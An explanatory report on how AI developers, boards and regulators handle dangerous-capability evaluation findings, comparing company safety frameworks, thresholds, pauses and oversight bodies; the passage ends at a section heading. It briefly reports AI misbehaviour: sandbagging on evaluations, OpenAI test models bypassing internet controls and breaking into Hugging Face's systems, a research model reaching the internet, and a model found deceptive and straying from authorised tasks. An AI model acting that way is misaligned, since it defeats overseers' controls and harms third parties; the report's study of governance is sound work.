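# Who Must Act When an AI Evaluation Finds a Dangerous Capability

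## What a capability finding is and what a duty to act consists of

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, of whether an AI model can do things that could contribute to severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems unaided. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests on their own models. Outside evaluators (organisations independent of the developer) and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also run them.

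A capability finding is a result suggesting that a model has, or may have, a dangerous capability. Somebody then has to decide what to do about it. Company officers, board members, outside evaluators, regulators and whistleblower offices can all learn of a finding, but knowing about it does not always oblige them to act. If nobody is obliged to act, the finding can go unaddressed.

### What the tests measure

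AI companies test for largely the same dangerous capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three most common concerns were that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or speed up AI development by doing AI research at expert level. Many companies also include chemical weapons. Some test for loss of control, which covers a model deceiving its developers, hiding its actions from them or copying itself onto other servers. Laws in California and New York address risks of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

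*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, measures how dangerous a capability is by how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. A high mark on a biology exam does not make a capability dangerous by that measure.

That is hard to measure directly, so developers estimate it in several ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, covers three methods. A relative assessment takes the least work. Testers compare the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe, and if the new one is consistently weaker on the relevant benchmarks, they usually don't need to test further. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a step that stops most would-be attackers, such as practical laboratory work, and testers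 check whether the model enables a novice to complete it. In a threat simulation, the most extensive method, novices attempt a long stretch of a mock attack with and without the model, and testers measure how much more often they succeed with it. Experts still have to interpret the results.

A capability evaluation usually produces mixed evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model the company released in September, is an example. Anthropic gave the model two long virology tasks, each covering the design of a complete process for acquiring a pathogen, and had decided beforehand that a score above 0.80 would be notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts average 0.221. But when Anthropic tested whether it could design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met all the criteria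 for only one pathogen out of ten, short of even the "low concern" mark. The human reviewers disagreed with one another. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero out of four.

### From a score to a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will need stronger safeguards. Developers write their thresholds into a safety framework, a published document on what they test for and what they will do if they find it. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use such weapons, with potential for catastrophic damage. That definition includes no score. Anthropic chose the 0.80 mark as a stand-in for one part of it, and passing the mark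 does not establish that a model has passed the threshold. After seeing all the results, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and treated Mythos 5.1 as though it did.

Other companies set their thresholds differently, which affects who ends up with a finding. For cyberattacks, OpenAI defines its thresholds by what the model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the extra harm to expect. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 framework had no cyber threshold, although the company kept testing for the capability. Companies also often rely on internal tests that nobody else can run, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

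METR introduced the idea of publishing thresholds in 2023. The first company policy followed that September, and OpenAI published its own in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, including thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. Legislators have since adopted parts of the practice in the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

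The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of possible company practices, advises making thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also acknowledges that the science of evaluation is too young for any set of tests to detect all the risks reliably. Anthropic's remark about CB-1 three years later suggests that this is still true.

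### Why someone has to judge

Tests can miss a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models did worse under evaluation than in other settings, a pattern researchers call sandbagging, and warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses the test questions gets a low score even if it could answer them. Anthropic took several of its Mythos 5.1 scores from an earlier version without those refusals built in, and even that version occasionally refused.

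Evaluations can also overstate a model's capability. Models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts. Anthropic also doubts the DNA-screening test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject some valid ones.

The tests for automated AI research are mostly no longer useful. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is the probable cause. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of the automated tests, so Anthropic did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on the experience of its own staff, who did not find the model close to replacing senior colleagues, and on internal measures that showed no sustained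 doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. METR's outside testing supported the same conclusion. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests heavily on the opinion of people inside the company, and Anthropic has withheld many of the internal measures from the public.

A developer that can prove neither that a model has a dangerous capability nor that it lacks one tends to say that it cannot rule the capability out. Anthropic put extra protections around an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with added safeguards for the same reason. This approach is cautious because it treats the capability as present until someone shows otherwise. But no test result forces a developer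 to adopt it, and another company with the same scores could just as truthfully report that it had found no proof of the capability.

The most prominent case so far is OpenAI's unreleased model Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements, and said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing.

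On September 1, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the threshold had been met. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark of exploit-writing, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in some web browsers. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. This is strong evidence, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the expert trials that OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system, so someone had to decide that this was enough.

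Crossing a threshold does not by itself stop a release, so somebody also had to decide what to do next. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, judged its new safeguards sufficient, and later that month released the model as its first at the Critical level. The company itself concluded that the model might have the capability, that it did have it, and that the safeguards were good enough. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

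Developers also have decisions to make about models that fall below a threshold. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, is a model that can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' work from the general microbiologists', which suggests that the model supplied expertise, though the sample was small and the task was defensive. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's lack of original ideas and its poor strategic judgement, and concluded that it was below CB-2, but still restricted access to some of its biology capabilities. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses similar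 restrictions on earlier Anthropic models that fell below the threshold, and proposes formal warning levels below the main thresholds to guide such decisions. The main thresholds can also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to those for novel weapons and automated AI research.

### Findings and incidents

OpenAI's August warning concerned what Astra might be able to do, and the model had not attacked anyone when it was published. During internal cybersecurity tests in July, other OpenAI models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two cases are easy to confuse because both involve OpenAI models and the same kind of skill, but OpenAI said in the August post that Astra had no part in the break-in.

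The break-in was an incident and the Astra result was a capability finding. Unlike a finding, an incident has a date and usually a victim, who has every reason to ask questions. Often only the developer's staff and whoever they choose to tell know about a finding. Reporting systems generally start from incidents. Bengio and colleagues describe incident reporting as documenting cases in which AI "has caused direct or indirect harm", which excludes test results and, strictly, near misses, which are events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one.

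There is a reasonable case for starting with incidents. A finding, unlike an incident, is partly an opinion, and an office that had to take in every inconclusive score would soon be overwhelmed. But a rule that waits for an incident cannot help prevent the first one.

### A duty to notify and a duty to act

A tenant notices a crack spreading across the bedroom ceiling and reports it in writing to the managing agent the same day, as the lease requires. The agent files the letter but doesn't inspect the crack, and the ceiling later collapses. If the lease doesn't require the agent to inspect reported damage, both the tenant and the agent have complied with it.

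The tenant had a duty to notify, which is an obligation to tell a named recipient about a finding or event. A duty to act, which the agent lacked, obliges the recipient to assess that information and decide how to respond. A recipient who examines a finding, decides that it needs no response and can give reasons has met this duty.

Much of the early thinking about AI findings covered only notification. In its 2023 document, the UK Government suggested that companies inform the relevant authorities when a model meets a risk threshold and again before release, once safeguards are in place, but it attached no duty to respond. Warning signs can also go unrecognized within a company. Before the Hugging Face break-in, one OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem in July.

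Five questions bring out these gaps, whatever route a finding takes.

1. Who receives the finding? A named officer or office is a firmer answer than "the company" or "the government", where each person can assume that someone else has read the letter.
2. What must they do with it? The duty may be to read it, to assess it, to reply, or to decide whether the model's training, use or release can go on. Often there is none.
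3. By when? In the Astra case 25 days passed between OpenAI's first warning and its firm conclusion, so an authority with a month to reply could have answered a question that was already out of date.
4. With what power? The strongest is the power to stop, meaning authority to delay, restrict or halt a model's training, its release, or its use inside the company. A recipient can have a duty to assess a finding and no such power, or the power and no duty to consider using it.
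5. What follows if they do nothing? There may be a penalty, or the finding may pass to someone with more authority, a step known as escalation. If neither happens, the finding stays with the person who has already ignored it.

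## How company safety frameworks turn a test result into a decision

A developer's own staff are usually the first to see that a model has a dangerous capability, and the company's safety framework says who they should report it to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow much the same process. Specialists test the model and write up the results, a senior person reviews the write-up and the planned safeguards, and then executives or an internal committee decide what happens to the model. The companies differ more in what they have promised to do after that decision.

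### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, centres on Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its released models and some that only its staff use. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too.

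The draft and the comments then go to chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model's development or release. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

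Anthropic can decide to develop or release a new model without waiting for the next Risk Report. The scaling officer's duties include approving these decisions. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed before, it publishes a separate analysis. It also reviews models before its staff start using them, and its August 2026 Risk Report covers this process.

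So when a finding reaches the person in a named post at Anthropic, that person has to make a decision, but the policy is much less strict about what the decision must be. For each capability threshold, it lists Anthropic's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model at CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include filters on dangerous exchanges and security against theft of the model. For automated AI research, it promises ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and public reports on progress.

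The industry column is more demanding. A developer whose model reaches the automated-research threshold should make a strong argument that users, thieves and malicious employees could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic hopes to meet this standard but writes that it "cannot commit to following" the column's recommendations "unilaterally".

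Anthropic has set itself one deadline that bears directly on findings about unreleased models. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks well above those it has already analysed in public. The deadline covers only risks from automated research and from misalignment, where a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend, so it doesn't apply to biological or cyber findings. The 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, not from a worrying test result, and the policy has no time limit for making that determination. Staff can keep using the model while colleagues write the analysis.

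### OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability levels. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The 2025 version left the safeguard standard for Critical models to be written later, and OpenAI committed to halting development of any such model until that standard was written.

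At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of safety leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and can recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so the group has a duty to assess findings but no power to stop a model. A board committee has that power. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay.

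OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with California and EU law. It applies to released models and, "in some cases", to internal models where the risk comes from the model getting around human oversight. It would not obviously apply to an internal model whose risk came only from its skill at biology.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the main framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company considered the original, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still used the framework's Critical level to classify Astra. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify its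 newer training practices.

### Google DeepMind

The main thresholds in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. The company uses early-warning tests to detect signs that a model is getting close to one. Google DeepMind's (2025) account of the previous version describes a fuller assessment around these tests, in which staff systematically identify risks, analyse the model's capabilities and explicitly decide whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains to help the company spot and evaluate risks.

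The company then has to write a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. An internal governance body must review and approve it before broad release, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. This is firmer than OpenAI's arrangement in one respect, because the reviewing body must approve the safety case, not just advise on it. But that body is still part of the company. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, welcomes the new levels and a tougher security standard, but calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

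In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its framework's safety-case approach to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its capability levels for machine-learning research, saying that such deployments can also pose risk. A finding about biology or hacking does not lead to the same safety case for internal use before release.

### Seven companies compared

The table adds four companies whose 2025 frameworks were among the twelve METR compared. The last column covers models that the public cannot yet use.

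| Company | Who receives a finding, and who decides | What the company promises | Deadline | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer receive it and decide | "Will" for its own plans; no unilateral promise to meet its industry-wide standard | None for deciding; 30 days to publish on some internal models | Covers misalignment and automated research |
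| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | Does not release a High model without sufficient safeguards | None | Requires safeguards during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance body reviews and decides | No broad release before approval; the framework as a whole "aims to" address severe risks | None | Covers large internal deployments at the machine-learning research levels |
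| Meta | Reviewers from several fields; a leadership team decides | "Will" stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | None | Covers development at the critical level |
| xAI | A "risk owner" for each type of risk | "May" shut a system down to prevent a catastrophe | None | Shutdown clause applies to running systems |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide | "Will" pause if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | None | Pause covers development |
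| Amazon | Model team's senior vice-president, chief security officer and lawyers receive it; senior leadership decides | "Will not" deploy a model past a threshold without safeguards | None | Main promise concerns deployment |

Meta and Microsoft promise in the strongest terms to stop, but only if they find that they cannot mitigate the risk. Each company judges this for itself, so a manager who believes that a planned safeguard will work does not have to stop.

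The lack of deadlines may matter more. Companies have an incentive to decide before a launch, because they cannot release the model until they do. When a finding concerns a model that staff already use, no launch depends on the decision, and the easiest course is to order more tests.

### Clauses that loosen the duty

A company can have a firm rule about dangerous models and still keep wide discretion over which models count as dangerous. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to apply stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, unless it could show that a model was far enough from the thresholds. An inconclusive result therefore meant applying the safeguards. Under version 3.4, the automated-research threshold is met "if we determine" that it is, and for the other thresholds Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed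 them. Anthropic still sometimes treats doubt as a reason for caution, as it did with Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons, but the current policy leaves more of that to its judgement.

Anthropic had a practical reason for moving away from the old rule, which required proof of safety that tests were becoming less able to provide. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the automated-research threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Rather than treat the threshold as crossed, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model might sabotage the company's work, and promised similar reports for later models.

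Anthropic eventually decided that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the decision in an amendment to Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on November 10, but found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic had decided this "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling in the pace of AI progress as well as an observed one.

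The timing is harder to judge. METR, which had seen an unredacted version of the August Risk Report, calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling in the threshold. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, almost four months passed before the determination, but it missed no deadline because there was none. After the determination, the company was still "evaluating the implications".

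Companies can also change their own rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the May and July versions both revised a capability threshold.

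Some revisions have been sensible. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. The delay posed little danger, and few people would want a company to run worse tests to meet a deadline, but Anthropic made the decision to extend the deadline itself after missing it.

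In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion as a risk category from its framework, saying it did not meet the company's criteria for severe harm. The first version of the framework had a Critical threshold for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing and argued that the need for a wider response from society does not relieve the company of its own responsibility. Once a company removes a category, its framework no longer provides a way for test results in that category to reach decision-makers.

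The most contested clauses concern competitors. Anthropic has promised to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. In the first, it has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could easily copy, the company promises only to make a significant effort to match it.

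None of this requires Anthropic to delay in a close race where one serious competitor is careless. That is probably the most dangerous situation, and it is a realistic one because several companies are releasing models of similar ability. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it will do so only if it first confirms that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, checks that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards at a more protective level. According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind takes a milder version of this position in its framework, acknowledging that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry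 adopts them widely.

Anthropic defends these clauses by pointing to a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices spread because companies compete for staff, and that a company at the front has more influence on what others do. There is also a technical argument that nobody can say years in advance which tests will reveal a dangerous capability or which controls will contain it, and Anthropic has found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid".

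Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Mowshowitz reads the new policy as built on flexibility, and so pays less attention than usual to its exact wording.

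The collective action argument is a serious reason for refusing to promise a unilateral pause, but it does much less to explain why companies keep the other kinds of discretion. A company that fears losing a race could still commit, for example, to decide within two weeks whether a model has crossed a threshold, to treat an inconclusive result as positive when choosing safeguards, or to give a month's notice before changing a threshold. These commitments would put the company at some disadvantage, but a far smaller one than pausing would.

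### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed attempt to grade the frameworks. It scores twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall into four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the whole process.

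The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate, to specify capability levels at which they would pause development, and to search systematically for risks that nobody had yet thought of. The missing pause levels matter most for a capability finding, because without them decision-makers have to work out during a crisis whether to pause, instead of settling it beforehand.

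These percentages rate the companies' written frameworks, and a company with a poor framework may still act well. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has newer grades for companies' overall safety, including failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

### Four decisions

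Companies' responses to findings are better evidence of how the frameworks work, and in May 2025 the text of Anthropic's policy had a clear effect. Because Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its weapons threshold, the policy then in force required ASL-3 protections, and the company applied them. The decision belonged to the chief executive and the scaling officer, at that time Amodei and Jared Kaplan, both co-founders. About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by amending the policy so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to the risk in question, which may be true.

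Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had been inactive for eleven months in chats with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded its February verdict. Regular reporting did bring the problem to light, but only after 133 million chats. The case also shows that someone has to check that safeguards are on after a company decides to apply them.

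OpenAI made a similar precautionary choice in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under its framework, the company's leadership made the final decision after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The classification required High-level safeguards for the release. By that December, OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk in cybersecurity, as Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg. This kind of precaution avoids arguments about inconclusive scores, and it is relatively easy to take when the company already has the safeguards.

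The framework played a smaller part in Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because the model's hacking ability was so far ahead of earlier models', Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold for the model to cross. Version 3.1, which took effect that month, made clear that Anthropic remained free to take measures such as pausing development whenever it thought them appropriate, but any company has that freedom. Anthropic used it cautiously in what was perhaps its most consequential release decision of the spring. The policy would not have stopped it from releasing the model more widely.

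OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons largely outside its capability thresholds. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on September 28, and reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. The High and Critical levels measure how much harm a model could enable, and a model can fail an alignment test without reaching either. Jain explained the decision in public, but the framework gives OpenAI's leadership the final say on a release.

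In all four cases the company chose caution, which reflects well on the people who decided. It is weaker evidence for the frameworks, because only the two decisions from 2025 followed from a capability threshold. A case in which executives wanted to release a model and the framework's text prevented them would be stronger evidence, but none of the four is clearly such a case.

### Pauses and staged reviews

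In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its framework. The framework called for a halt in development until OpenAI had a safeguard standard for that level, so the company was writing the standard while a model that might need it was already in development. It had already paused some internal activities, and on August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This was narrower than a complete halt, and eWeek reported at the time that OpenAI had not said when its largest run would resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the wider changes to the early evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face.

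A second pause was broader. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Because the trigger was an event during research, the company did not have to decide whether a score had passed a threshold, which may be why it could act so broadly.

During that pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. The proposal would still require developers to make the case for continuing, whereas under the older process training stops only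 if someone finds a problem.

OpenAI had put part of this into practice by the time it published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. The document divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Somebody must therefore consider a finding at two points, the first before most staff can use the model. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). For other problems, OpenAI can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

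The automatic stop comes closer than any other response in these arrangements to needing no decision. It works because a network connection is easy to detect. Dangerous capabilities are rarely that easy to detect, so someone has to weigh the evidence before anyone gives the order that takes 35 seconds to carry out.

On November 30, three weeks after Anthropic disclosed that it had met its automated-research threshold, Amodei wrote that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy required such a pause only if one of its conditions about competitors applied. Amodei presents the company's recent actions, which he hopes to formalise over time, as first steps towards a set of proposed laws. These would include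 speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A pause on general release does not by itself limit what Anthropic's staff do with unreleased models, and the automated-research threshold is mainly about the work those models do inside the company.

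## Boards, trusts and other bodies above management

The executives who decide what to do about a finding usually also have an interest in launching the model on time. At Anthropic, Amodei is one of the two people who judge each Risk Report, and as chief executive he is also responsible for the company's sales. At OpenAI, the leaders who plan a release can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice on it. Even an executive acting in good faith has a strong reason to see a borderline score as acceptable after promising customers a new model by October. A board or a trust may be able to overrule that executive, but only if it hears about the finding in time.

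### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC. In 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stepped down from the committee that year. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), joined in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation says he takes no part in OpenAI matters or model evaluations in his government job.

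The committee has the strongest power to stop a release of any independent body at the three companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from it. Not For Private Gain, which monitors those commitments, reports that the committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and may require extra safeguards or halt a release. The company's own directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' returns, when deciding such questions.

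Kolter has used this power. He testified that, besides the two delays the committee formally requested, its requests for more data before a final review held up other models, and that management did not push back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were or what worried the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether a capability finding caused any of the delays.

The committee's right to information is weaker than its power. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it also sends the committee material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. So the managers whose decisions the committee oversees prepare its briefings, and a finding about a model that only staff use might not come up until someone wants to release that model.

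In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff knew of suspicious activity by AI agents. On June 27, 2026, they linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these events. OpenAI has since asked the committee to oversee the investigation.

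The committee also has few people to look for problems. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, although Kolter does not and Christiano is only an observer there. Christiano, at least, seems unlikely to approve things without scrutiny. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

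The committee has a general duty to oversee safety practices, but no public document requires it to take up a particular finding or to decide on one by a certain date. The contract behind the approval right may be stricter, but OpenAI has not published it.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision on a Risk Report after management has made it. They have a duty to act only when the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, because it then needs their approval. Otherwise, the policy gives them only a right to be informed.

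The board could still intervene, because under ordinary company law it appoints the chief executive and can instruct them. The trust has no such authority over a model. According to Anthropic, the trust selects board members and advises the board and the company's leaders. Its members own no shares in the company. Weinberg reported, citing a person familiar with the arrangement, that they receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings.

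Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan. The company filed to go public on October 26, and Fortune described the terms in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The trust still elects a majority of the directors. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, and that control lasts until fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

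Amodei, who receives findings at Anthropic, is one of those founders. Together they can outvote all the other shareholders on most questions, but they cannot choose most of the board. This is a real check that public shareholders at most founder-controlled companies lack, though it works slowly. If the trustees thought Amodei had misjudged a biology result, they could advise against the release, try to persuade the directors or eventually elect different ones, but they could not hold back the model themselves.

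### Google DeepMind's councils

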